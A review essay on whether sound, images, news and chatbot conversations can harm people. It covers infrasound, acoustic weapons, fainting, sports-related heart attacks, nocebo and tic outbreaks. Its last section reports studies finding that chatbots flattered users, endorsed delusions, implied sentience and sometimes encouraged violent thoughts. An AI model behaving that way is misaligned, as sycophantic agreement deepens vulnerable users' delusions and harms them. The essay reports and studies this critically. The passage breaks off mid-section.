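Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz (20 vibrations a second). Wind turbines, traffic and ventilation systems produce it, and some people who live near turbines blame it for insomnia, dizziness and nausea. If they are right, infrasound would be harder to avoid than audible noise, because people who can't hear it don't know to move away.

People can hear infrasound if it is strong enough. In *Should limit values be set for infrasound caused by wind turbines?*, Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska, Wszołek and colleagues (2025) put the average hearing threshold at 96 decibels for a 10-hertz tone and 108 decibels for a 5-hertz tone. Each extra 20 decibels means ten times the sound pressure. Near wind farms, infrasound is usually 15 to 20 decibels below the threshold. Heartbeat and breathing produce stronger infrasound than this in the inner ear.

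Four controlled experiments have tested whether infrasound at such levels affects people. Marshall and colleagues (2023) studied sleep in Sydney, in a trial that Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska's team considers comprehensive and carefully controlled. Ascone, Kling and colleagues (2021) put infrasound generators in bedrooms in Hamburg for *A longitudinal, randomized experimental pilot study*. Małecki, Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues (2023) tested the attention of students in Kraków for *Does Stochastic and Modulated Wind Turbine Infrasound Affect Human Mental Performance*. Scatterty, VonStein and colleagues (2026) measured mood and stress in students in Edmonton for *Infrasound exposure is linked to aversive responding*.

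| Experiment | Participants | Infrasound | Average hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | 37 adults | 1.6 to 20 hertz at about 90 decibels, for 72 hours | Above the level used; no participant could sense the infrasound |
| Ascone and colleagues | 38 adults, 23 of them exposed | 6 hertz at 80 to 90 decibels, eight hours a night for 28 nights | About 105 decibels |
| Małecki and colleagues | 129 students, 64 of them exposed to turbine infrasound | 83 decibels on a scale weighted for infrasound, for 70 to 80 minutes | About 96 decibels on the same scale |
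| Scatterty and colleagues | 36 students, half of them exposed | 18 hertz at 75 to 78 decibels, for just under five minutes | About 86 decibels |

The Sydney trial has the strongest design. Its participants were healthy but sensitive to noise, and nearly all completed three stays in a sleep laboratory, at least ten days apart. During one stay, loudspeakers produced infrasound. During another, the loudspeakers moved in the same way but produced no infrasound, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them could tell these two stays apart. The third stay had audible traffic noise.

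People spent 1.4 minutes less awake during the night with infrasound than with the silent loudspeakers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.6 minutes less to 3.9 minutes more, so infrasound is unlikely to disturb sleep much. Traffic noise kept people awake for an extra 6 minutes, which shows that the trial could detect a modest effect. Infrasound made a statistically significant difference to 5 of the 62 outcomes, when chance would produce about three. Three of the five were slight improvements, including a fall in blood pressure of about 2 millimetres of mercury.

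The Hamburg experiment lasted longer but had weaker controls, since the experimenter knew who had a working generator. Ascone's team compared 21 measures of symptoms, sleep and mental performance. Only physical symptoms differed between the groups, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. It is also unclear which group changed, because the group labels in one follow-up test don't match the group sizes.

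Brain scans after the 28 nights showed that, relative to the comparison group, the exposed group had lost grey matter in three small regions, two in the cerebellum and one above and behind the left ear. The losses were not significantly linked to the change in physical symptoms, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the changes were harmful. The comparison group had only 15 people, so the study should be repeated before anyone treats the losses as an injury.

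In an experiment in Kraków, infrasound made no difference to students' scores on an attention test. But 29.7% of students exposed to turbine infrasound felt pressure changes in the head, compared with 9.3% of those with no added sound, and 34.4% felt physical or mental discomfort, compared with 14.0%. However, the students may have noticed the sound. The loudspeakers produced more energy near 20 hertz than the team intended, and 48.4% of the exposed students perceived a change in conditions, compared with 23.3% of the others.

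The students also took part in 15 class groups, each with a single type of exposure. A stuffy room or a tiring lesson could have affected a whole group at once, so the 129 answers are less informative than answers from 129 people tested separately. Małecki's team thinks awareness of the sound, tiredness before class or uncontrolled background infrasound explains the complaints better than a direct effect of turbine infrasound.

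### The positive result from 2026

Scatterty's team found more signs of harm after a much shorter exposure. Students listened to calming or unsettling music for about five minutes, with or without infrasound from hidden loudspeakers. Each of the four groups had nine students. They gave saliva samples before the music and 20 minutes after it began, so the team could measure cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress.

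Cortisol rose in the students exposed to infrasound, a moderate effect (rank correlation 0.39, *p* = 0.022). They were also more irritable and less interested, and they rated the music as sadder. Infrasound accounted for about 10% of the variation in irritability and 25% in the sadness ratings. Expectation is an unlikely explanation, because the students couldn't identify the infrasound better than chance and their guesses had no detectable link to their cortisol.

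Chance is a more plausible explanation, at least for the mood results. The students rated 46 items about their mood and the music. Even if infrasound had no effect, about two of these would be likely to pass the usual 5% test, and four did. A strict correction for 46 tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.001. The strongest result, for sadness, had a *p*-value of 0.002, and irritability only just passed the ordinary test at 0.049. The researchers made no overall correction, and they call the individual items descriptive signals, not confirmed findings.

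The cortisol result is harder to dismiss because it was one of the main outcomes and doesn't rely on what students reported. But cortisol varies with the time of day and may vary with the menstrual cycle. The team did not record where students were in their cycles, although 27 of the 36 students were women. Random assignment balances such differences less reliably in groups of nine than in large groups.

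The sample was also too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they find, because smaller estimates would not have been statistically significant. An experiment would need about 75 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in irritability as large as the one reported, and more if the true effect is smaller.

If the effect is real, the frequency might explain why the Hamburg experiment did not find it. The ear is far more sensitive at 18 hertz than at 6 hertz, and the most sensitive 5% to 10% of people can hear an 18-hertz tone at about 76 decibels. Some students may have been close to hearing the infrasound without recognising it. However, the Sydney trial included frequencies up to 20 hertz and found no increase in cortisol or irritability over three days.

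Unlike these experiments, a Finnish study selected people who already blamed infrasound for their symptoms. It exposed them to recordings with the highest levels of infrasound measured near local wind farms. They detected the infrasound no better than other people did, and it did not change their annoyance, heart rate or skin conductance. Their symptoms may still be real, since experiments that changed what people expected from wind farms also changed how they felt.

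### Acoustic weapons

In the 1990s, some military journals claimed that infrasound weapons would make a gunman retch and have bowel spasms without doing lasting damage. The physicist Jürgen Altmann checked these claims against the scientific literature and the physics of strong sound. In *Acoustic Weapons?* (1999), he found no hard evidence that infrasound causes vomiting or loss of bowel control, even at 170 decibels or more. Sound at 170 decibels carries about 100 million times as much power per square metre as the infrasound in the Sydney trial.

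Audible sound has clearer effects. Discomfort begins at about 120 decibels and ear pain at about 140, where a few tenths of a second can permanently damage hearing. Eardrums rupture at about 160 decibels. Low notes of 50 to 100 hertz can cause intolerable sensations in the chest, but only above 150 decibels. Explosions can rupture the lungs at roughly 200 decibels.

Reaching such levels at a distance is difficult. Low-frequency sound spreads in nearly all directions, so its level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. High-frequency sound can form a beam, but at very high power the waves become distorted and lose much of their energy to the air. Altmann estimated that a source about a metre across, with tens of kilowatts, might produce 150 decibels at 10 metres but only 100 to 130 at 50 metres. Altmann's full assessment, *Acoustic weapons* (2001), concluded that ear pain, loss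 of balance and other profound effects seem unachievable beyond about 50 metres with a source of that size. Effects could be stronger indoors, especially if the room resonates.

Someone designing a sound file cannot get around these limits. Małecki's team used two concert loudspeakers, each 1.5 metres wide, and could not match the output of a wind turbine at 5 hertz. Phones and laptops have far smaller speakers, so they would produce almost no infrasound from a file that contained it. Earplugs and earmuffs also reduce the sound that reaches the eardrum by 15 to 45 decibels.

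The acoustic devices that police and armies use are powerful loudhailers, which broadcast speech or a piercing tone in a narrow beam. The US military first used them in Iraq in 2004, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Impacts of Crowd-Control Weapons*. One manufacturer says its devices are in service in more than 100 countries. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights warn that the sound can also hurt bystanders and police.

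Physicians for Human Rights' *Acoustic Weapons* (2026) lists pain, nausea and temporary hearing loss among the effects of focused sound. Article 36 (2020), a group that campaigns on weapons, adds permanent hearing loss, and MDLinx's *Sonic weapons and their shocking health toll* mentions case reports of hearing loss, ear pain and tinnitus. After police used a loudhailer at the 2009 G20 summit in Pittsburgh, a bystander sued over permanent hearing damage, and the city paid $72,000 to settle. Little peer-reviewed research exists on long-term effects, and nobody seems to have counted how many people have been exposed to the devices, so the share injured is unknown.

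These injuries come from loudness, so they fall outside the definition of a cognitive hazard. The Mosquito, a device that emits a high-pitched tone, is a partial exception because its pitch determines whom it affects. Younger people find the tone painful, and most people over 30 can't hear it. But it works because high-frequency hearing declines with age, and a young person can escape by walking away.

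### Havana syndrome

From late 2016, American diplomats in Havana reported hearing strange, piercing noises and then suffering headaches, dizziness and trouble with hearing and memory. Officials at first suspected a sonic weapon. Some staff had recorded the noises, and in 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z matched the best-known recording to the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket. The match doesn't explain what caused the symptoms.

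Another theory is that pulsed microwaves were responsible. A strong pulse warms tissue in the head very slightly, and the sudden expansion sends a pressure wave to the inner ear, which the person hears as a click or buzz. Foster, Garrett and Ziskin (2021), in *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be "Weaponized"?*, point out that nobody has detected microwave exposure in the affected people. They consider a weapon based on this effect unlikely, though they can't exclude it because little information about high-power equipment is public. A loudspeaker doesn't emit microwaves, so no audio file could reproduce the effect.

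Other researchers attribute many of the cases to suggestion, or to ordinary illnesses that people noticed and linked together only after the alarm was raised. In January 2025, five of seven US intelligence agencies still judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, while the other two were less certain. The case is poor evidence that the pattern of a sound can injure people, whatever made the diplomats ill.

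### Binaural beats

Websites and apps sell recordings called binaural beats, sometimes as "digital drugs" that supposedly relax, excite or intoxicate the listener. The recordings require only headphones. If one ear receives a 400-hertz tone and the other a 410-hertz tone, the listener hears a single tone that seems to pulse ten times a second. The pulse arises in the brainstem, where signals from the two ears meet, and is not present in the sound reaching either ear.

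Sellers claim that brain waves synchronise with the pulse and that this changes how the listener feels. Małecki and colleagues cite reports that binaural beats alter brain waves and can help with relaxation and sleep. But of the 14 experiments that Ingendoh and colleagues reviewed in 2023, five supported the idea that brain waves follow the pulse, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results.

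In an international survey of about 30,000 people, mostly drug users, Barratt and colleagues (2022) found that about 5% had listened to binaural beats in the past year. Most of these listeners wanted to relax or fall asleep, and about 12% hoped for a drug-like effect. The survey did not test whether they got one. No controlled experiment seems to have shown that binaural beats can intoxicate or injure anyone, whereas a bright light flashing ten times a second makes nearly everyone hallucinate.

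## Harm from fear and expectation

The meaning of an image, sound or text can affect the body in two ways. Strong emotion changes heart rate and blood pressure within seconds, and expecting to become ill can cause symptoms even when nothing harmful is present. For example, some people who live near wind turbines feel ill. Controlled trials have found little evidence that infrasound at the levels turbines produce is harmful, and the claims these people have heard about turbines may be enough to cause their symptoms.

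### Fainting at blood and injury

Fear usually makes the heart beat faster. In people with blood-injury-injection phobia, an intense fear of blood, wounds and needles, the heart often speeds up at first but then slows, and blood pressure drops. Less blood reaches the brain, so they feel dizzy and sick and may lose consciousness. Doctors call this a vasovagal faint. *The Impact of Relational and Organizational–Environmental Aspects in Hospital Blood Collection* describes such episodes as short, with complete recovery. The main danger is the fall, which can cause a concussion or a broken bone.

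About 3% to 4% of people have this phobia, according to *Blood Injury and Injection Phobia*. That is more than a hundred times the usual estimate for photosensitive epilepsy, but many people with the phobia have never fainted. Most figures on fainting involve real needles. *The incidence of vasovagal reactions during earlobe piercing* cites a finding that 56% of people with needle phobia have lost consciousness during an injection or blood test. Real needles also cause pain, so pictures of them probably have a weaker effect.

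Films can make some people faint. In 1984 the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst and colleagues showed a film of chest surgery to 18 people with blood phobia. Their heart rate and blood pressure typically rose while they waited and fell once the film began. Everyone in the experiment already had the phobia, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary viewers would faint. Öst later taught patients to tense their large muscles at the first sign of dizziness, which raises blood pressure and often prevents fainting. Even a short warning therefore gives people a chance to protect themselves.

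A story can apparently have the same effect without pictures. The American novelist Chuck Palahniuk has said that, from 2003 onwards, dozens of people fainted at public readings of "Guts", his short story about gruesome accidents. This is plausible, because some people with the phobia faint just from anticipating an injury. But the count is Palahniuk's own, he had a book to promote, and nobody seems to have recorded medical details or the total number of listeners. Hot, crowded rooms also make people faint, and once the story was notorious, some listeners would have arrived expecting to faint.

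### Heart emergencies during football matches

Televised football matches look much the same whichever teams are playing, so if some are followed by more heart attacks than others, the cause is probably what those matches mean to viewers or how viewers behave while watching.

The best-known evidence comes from the 2006 World Cup in Germany. *Cardiovascular events during World Cup soccer* (Wilbert-Lampen et al., 2008) used emergency doctors' records of acute heart problems in and around Munich to compare the tournament with the weeks before and after it and with the same months in 2003 and 2005. On days when Germany played, heart emergencies were 2.66 times as frequent as usual (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 3.04). The rate was highest in the two hours after kick-off.

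NEJM Clinician reported that when Germany played, emergencies in Munich rose about fourfold in people with known coronary disease and doubled in everyone else. Matches between other countries generally had no effect. *Christmas, national holidays, sport events, and time factors*, a study of Swedish heart patients, notes that the Munich increase was largest for Germany's quarter-final and semi-final and absent when the team played for third place. This pattern suggests that the importance of the match mattered more than watching football itself.

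The absolute risk was small. The study covered 4,279 patients over 276 days, which implies about 15 patients on an ordinary day and about 25 more on each day Germany played. Munich alone had about 1.3 million inhabitants, so fewer than 1 in 50,000 people in the area had a heart emergency because of any one match. Deaths from heart attacks did not rise, according to *Negative Impact of the UEFA European Soccer Championship*.

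Most later studies have found a much smaller effect or none. The most direct comparison is with the 2014 World Cup, which Germany won. Keller, Hobohm and colleagues (2021), in *Total numbers and in-hospital mortality of patients with myocardial infarction in Germany*, counted heart-attack admissions across the country. Their totals work out at 587 a day on Germany's match days and 575 a day during the rest of the tournament. An effect as large as the one in Munich would have produced about 1,500 a day. Admissions over the full tournament were only about 2% higher than in the same weeks of 2013 and 4% higher than in 2015.

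Barone-Adesi and colleagues' *It is just a game* found a relative risk of 1.01 (1 means no difference) on days when Italy's national team played. The Swedish study also found no increase, even for Sweden's own matches. *Football spectatorship and selected acute cardiovascular events* found no increase among Polish men during three tournaments.

Fans may also put off going to hospital until a match is over, which would hide some heart attacks from these studies. Ades and Shusterman (2026), in *Watching the Game, Skipping the Hospital*, found that during three World Cups, heart-attack admissions in Brazil were 7% lower and heart-failure admissions 11% lower on days when the national team played. They also cite a 20.6% fall in emergency visits during derby matches in Lisbon. Such delays could hide a small effect, but even if a fifth of patients stayed at home, an increase as large as Munich's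 would still appear as a doubling of admissions.

A team's defeat may harm its supporters more than watching the match does. *Associations of cardiovascular disease morbidity and mortality* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 19 studies of major tournaments. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose by 19% when the local team lost and fell by 12% when it won, leaving an overall increase of 3%. Non-fatal cases rose by 17%, but without the Munich study the increase was 7% and could have been due to chance. *Admissions for myocardial infarction and World Cup football* found 55 more heart-attack admissions than expected in England over the three days starting with the team's penalty shoot-out defeat by Argentina in 1998. It found no such increase for England's other matches. This is weaker evidence than a pattern across many matches, because admissions can be unusually high by chance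 around any single match.

Small numbers of cases can also make an effect look dramatic. After the European Championship held in 2021, researchers reported an 11-fold rise in takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakening of the heart that strong emotion can trigger. Barone-Adesi (2023) disputed their calculation. One set of their figures, 10 cases in 4 days against 13 in 20 days, gives a less than fourfold rise in the daily rate.

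Stressful matches probably trigger some heart attacks in people who already have heart disease, but the increase across a whole population is likely to be a few per cent. Emotion may not be the only cause, because fans also drink, smoke, overeat, lose sleep and forget their medicines. Studies of whole populations can't separate these habits from the stress of the match, and they usually can't show whether the patients were watching.

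### Distress from news coverage

News of a disaster can upset people who were never in danger. Two to four weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States (*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, 2014). People who reported following six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the attack had more symptoms of acute stress than people who had been directly exposed to the bombing.

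That is a correlation, so the coverage may not have caused all of the distress. People who were already frightened may have watched more news, and those who felt worst may have remembered watching more than they did. The researchers adjusted for earlier records of the participants' mental health, which makes the first explanation less likely, but someone with no previous problems could still have been badly shaken by the bombing and turned to the news for that reason. A 2019 follow-up by the same group found that distress after the bombing predicted heavier viewing after a mass shooting in Orlando three years later, so the influence seems to run in both directions.

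Experiments can show causation, but only for mild effects, and the evidence for serious distress remains correlational. *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that a few minutes of pandemic news worsened people's mood, while stories about kindness during the pandemic did not. One experiment used videos by a YouTube performer whom the participants already followed, because viewers might respond more strongly to someone they felt they knew.

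News reports of suicide are a boundary case. The harm comes through a person's own action and usually depends on existing distress, so it is not an involuntary effect of perception like a seizure or a faint. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of celebrity suicides and found that suicides in the population rose by about 13% in the following weeks. These studies compare whole populations and rarely show whether the people who died had seen the reports. *The spread of mind*, a review of psychological contagion, says that imitation may be especially important among adolescents. Stories about people who came through a crisis may reduce suicides.

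### Symptoms from infrasound that wasn't there

In *Can expectations produce symptoms from infrasound associated with wind turbines?*, Crichton and colleagues (2014) tested whether expecting symptoms from infrasound could cause them, which would be a nocebo effect. They randomly assigned 54 volunteers in New Zealand to watch one of two short films. One contained alarming material from the internet, including accounts by people who blamed wind farms for their symptoms. In the other, experts explained why infrasound from turbines should not make anyone ill. Every volunteer was then exposed to ten minutes of real infrasound and ten minutes of silence that they believed was infrasound.

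Volunteers who had seen the alarming film reported more and stronger symptoms during both sessions, while the others reported no change. The symptoms therefore depended on the warning, not the sound. In a second experiment, Crichton's team played recorded wind-farm sound to 60 people. Those who had been told it was harmful felt worse, and those who had been told it was good for them felt better.

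Random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect. But the volunteers rated their own symptoms, and some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The symptoms were also mild and the sessions lasted minutes, so the experiments can't show whether expectation alone would keep someone ill for years.

Complaints about wind farms suggest that expectation might contribute to symptoms. *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms* found that 33 of 51 farms had never drawn a complaint about noise or health. About 90% of complainants first complained after 2009, when opponents began to emphasise health risks, although many of the turbines had already been running for years. In a Finnish survey that Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues cite, 15% of people within 2.5 kilometres of a turbine blamed infrasound for symptoms, compared with 5% of all respondents.

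Expectation doesn't explain every complaint. Audible turbine noise can annoy people and disturb their sleep, and those who live closest hear the most of it. They may also dislike the view or the flickering shadows of the blades. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* argues that expectation is the main cause of the wider range of symptoms, including nausea, earache and blurred vision.

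### How symptoms spread through a group

In mass psychogenic illness, people also take their expectations from one another. *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (Jones, 2000) describes a typical outbreak at an American high school. A teacher noticed a smell like petrol and developed a headache, nausea and dizziness. Pupils began to feel ill too, and emergency crews evacuated the building. About 100 people went to hospital that day, and about 70 more went when the outbreak recurred five days later. Tests of the patients and the building found no toxic cause. People who had seen someone else fall ill were more likely to have symptoms.

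Across nine such outbreaks with 1,571 patients, 67% reported headache, 46% dizziness and 41% nausea, while only 4% lost consciousness. These symptoms resemble the milder complaints after the *Pokémon* broadcast, but they are so common that they do little to identify a cause. Jones stresses that the patients are normally healthy people who usually recover quickly once they leave the place where the outbreak began.

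Some outbreaks affect movement instead, causing twitches, jerks and trouble walking. Martindale and Mink report in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (2022) that these symptoms can last for weeks or months, while the common, anxious form typically ends within a day. In 2011 and 2012, 19 people connected with a high school in Le Roy, New York, developed sudden, tic-like movements and noises. Some posted videos of themselves online, and doctors suspected that these videos and the intense news coverage helped the symptoms spread.

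### Tic-like illness and online videos

People with Tourette syndrome make repeated sudden movements and sounds called tics. These normally begin in early childhood with simple actions such as blinking or throat-clearing. In 2019, specialists began to see teenagers and adults who had suddenly started to shout phrases, swear or hit things. Doctors call these actions functional tic-like behaviours. Patients experience them as involuntary, but their pattern differs from that of typical tics and no brain damage explains them.

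*Stop that! It's not Tourette's* (Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues, 2022) attributes an outbreak of mass psychogenic illness in Germany to a YouTube channel about a young man's life with Tourette syndrome. The channel started in February 2019, and the first patient came to the researchers' clinic in Hannover that May. Patients shouted some of the same phrases as the man in the videos, including the German for "flying sharks", and some had given their condition a name, as he had. The researchers call this the first such outbreak to spread solely through social media.

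The shared phrases are strong evidence that the videos shaped the symptoms, because unconnected teenagers are very unlikely to have all invented the same ones. But the phrases don't show that the videos caused the illness. A distressed teenager might have developed some other functional symptom without them, and the videos may only have determined which symptom appeared. The German outbreak began before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic can't have started it, though it may have contributed to later cases.

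Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Caution*, object that Müller-Vahl's team gave no figures for how common such cases were before and during the outbreak, and no data for their suggestion that climate anxiety and the pandemic were triggers. They also argue that these cases are harder to distinguish from Tourette syndrome than the team implied, because people with ordinary tics often copy others too, and many have both kinds of symptom. They warn that calling patients attention-seeking adds to stigma, and criticise the team for diagnosing people from their online videos.

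Later research has supplied some of the missing numbers. In Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022), in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, the Hannover clinic described 32 patients aged 11 to 53. Nearly half already had Tourette syndrome, about 91% had watched the channel before their new symptoms began, and 47% had accidentally injured themselves. Gary, Shaw and McGuire (2026), in *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors*, bring together 39 studies from several countries. The share of patients who had seen videos of tics varied greatly:

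| Where doctors saw the patients | Patients | Had seen tic videos |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary | 83 | 100% |
| Copenhagen | 53 | 57% |
| Birmingham | 105 | 50% |
| Catania | 11 | 36% |
| Sydney | 22 | 18% |
| International registry of ten centres | 294 | 57% |

Even the 100% in Calgary is hard to interpret without knowing how many healthy teenagers had seen the same videos. Another Calgary study compared 35 patients with people with Tourette syndrome and with healthy volunteers, and found no significant difference in exposure. In a cluster of eight girls at a Minnesota school, investigators thought direct contact between pupils was a more likely cause than social media. Videos therefore seem to matter a lot in some outbreaks and little or not at all in others.

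The share of viewers affected is also uncertain. In a survey of 9,253 people in Germany, 0.17% to 0.36% had symptoms that fitted the video-linked illness, depending on how strict the definition was. The lower figure would mean more than 100,000 people nationwide, but it is based on 16 people who described their own symptoms, none of whom had a formal diagnosis of a functional disorder. The Hannover clinic saw 53 patients with the illness between 2019 and 2023, so the survey probably counted many mild or mistaken cases.

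Most patients recover at least partly. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues interviewed 30 of the Hannover patients an average of 26 months later (*Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness*, 2025). Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved and four had not changed. Cutting down on social media made no detectable difference, which suggests that the illness no longer depended on the videos once it had started. In the international registry, about 80% of patients also had a psychiatric condition, most often anxiety. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics*, a 2026 review, concludes that social media still influences new cases.

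### Why these harms are hard to make reliable

Fainting comes closest to a reliable effect. It can happen within minutes, and measurable changes in heart rate and blood pressure precede it. But it mostly affects people who already fear blood or injury, and repeated exposure, which therapists use to treat the phobia, weakens that fear. If someone tried to improve a frightening film by testing version after version on the same volunteers, the volunteers would gradually stop reacting.

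Heart attacks are far too rare to guide this kind of search. The emotion behind them is also hard to create artificially. A penalty shoot-out is stressful mainly because viewers have cared about their team for years and the result is real. False news could also exploit existing attachments, but only among people who believed it and only until they learned the truth.

Correct information can undo some of the harm from expectation, though it would not protect a photosensitive person from flashing light. In Fremer's study in Hannover, 12.5% of patients improved as soon as doctors explained the diagnosis. In a 2015 experiment, Crichton and Petrie found that explaining the nocebo effect reduced the symptoms of volunteers who had heard alarming claims about infrasound.

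A warning can itself cause symptoms. If a trusted authority announced that an AI-made video gave people headaches, some viewers would probably get one from watching a harmless copy. The number of complaints would then be weak evidence of the video's own effects.

All these effects depend on people's existing beliefs, health and circumstances, so a single film or text will affect most of its audience weakly or not at all. Media that adapt to one person are less limited by this variation. A chatbot can learn what a user fears and return to it over weeks of conversation, which may help to explain the reported cases of chatbot-related delusions.

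## What AI-written text does to readers

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare replies, then making the kinds they prefer more likely. Apart from a few laboratory experiments that optimise sentences against brain scans, chatbots are the nearest existing test of what happens when computers optimise language for its effect on readers. This training rewards pleasing replies, so any harm is a side effect. Persuasion experiments are a more direct test, because researchers choose a particular effect and measure how much each method of optimisation adds to it.

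### Delusions after long conversations

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, describes how chatbot-related delusions typically develop. The user starts with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions. The chatbot agrees with a mistaken idea, the user builds on it and the chatbot agrees again, until the user loses touch with reality. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, this process takes days or weeks and rarely has a single tipping point.

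*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. Chatbots flattered or agreed with the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance. About 21% of chatbot messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages.

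One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the same kind of logs to test who influenced whom. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. But the people in the logs had all shown signs of delusion, so the result can't show how others would respond to the same replies.

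*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a chatbot user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can become confident in a false idea if the chatbot favours messages that support the user's opinion. Citing accurate sources may not prevent this, because a selection of true facts can still be one-sided.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment that found a mild version of the effect in real people. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. The experiment shows how agreement can raise confidence without adding knowledge, although being too sure about a puzzle is far from a delusion.

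### How common the delusions are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, which would put the number showing such signs at about 560,000 a week.

The estimate covers anyone whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide, more than four times the share that OpenAI flagged, and some people with the condition use chatbots.

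OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms. The system would flag 70 out of every 100,000 users. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users, about 50 of those 70 would be mistakes. It could also miss people who are ill but show no sign of it in their messages. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often similar people become ill without using a chatbot.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate, and the later figures come from medical records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about 215,712 mental-health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

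Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, including 11 (0.02% of all the patients) with delusions. Another 32 used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Both searches probably missed cases, since staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. They may also include patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Bergson's team considers its figure of 0.013% consistent with OpenAI's, but the comparison means little because the team measured a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in a single week and individual messages.

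### Cause, trigger or coincidence

A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, trigger or worsen it in someone already vulnerable, or have no effect on an illness that was starting anyway. Some cases must be coincidence. If 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, which is close to the usual estimate, 800 million users would have about 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots were harmless. People who are becoming ill may also use chatbots more because they can't sleep or have withdrawn from their friends.

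Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. She also arrived at hospital with a fever and confusion after a week of total insomnia, so a physical illness could have contributed.

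Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, collected 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. We can't tell from such a collection how often the timing was a coincidence.

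In Tennessee, Bergson's team judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had been healthy. In another six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion. It was the first psychotic episode for 17 patients, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so nearly all had earlier problems.

*Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 article, lists insomnia, isolation and an existing tendency to psychosis among the common features of reported cases. Some patients were taking stimulants or drugs that act on dopamine, which can cause psychosis on their own.

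*The Parallel Consultation*, another 2026 review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. There is no formal proof, but worsening is more plausible than that suggests. In the logs, chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions, and in the experiment with the hidden rule, agreement raised people's confidence. There is much less evidence that chatbots make previously healthy people psychotic.

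A trial that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, but changes to the chatbots could provide indirect evidence. Twenty-four of the Tennessee cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too much with users, in May 2024, but chatbots were also becoming more popular at the time and doctors more alert to the problem. OpenAI later reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, but this figure doesn't show whether fewer users became ill.

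### Loneliness and attachment in ordinary use

Most people who use chatbots do not become delusional, and trials of ordinary use have found only small effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

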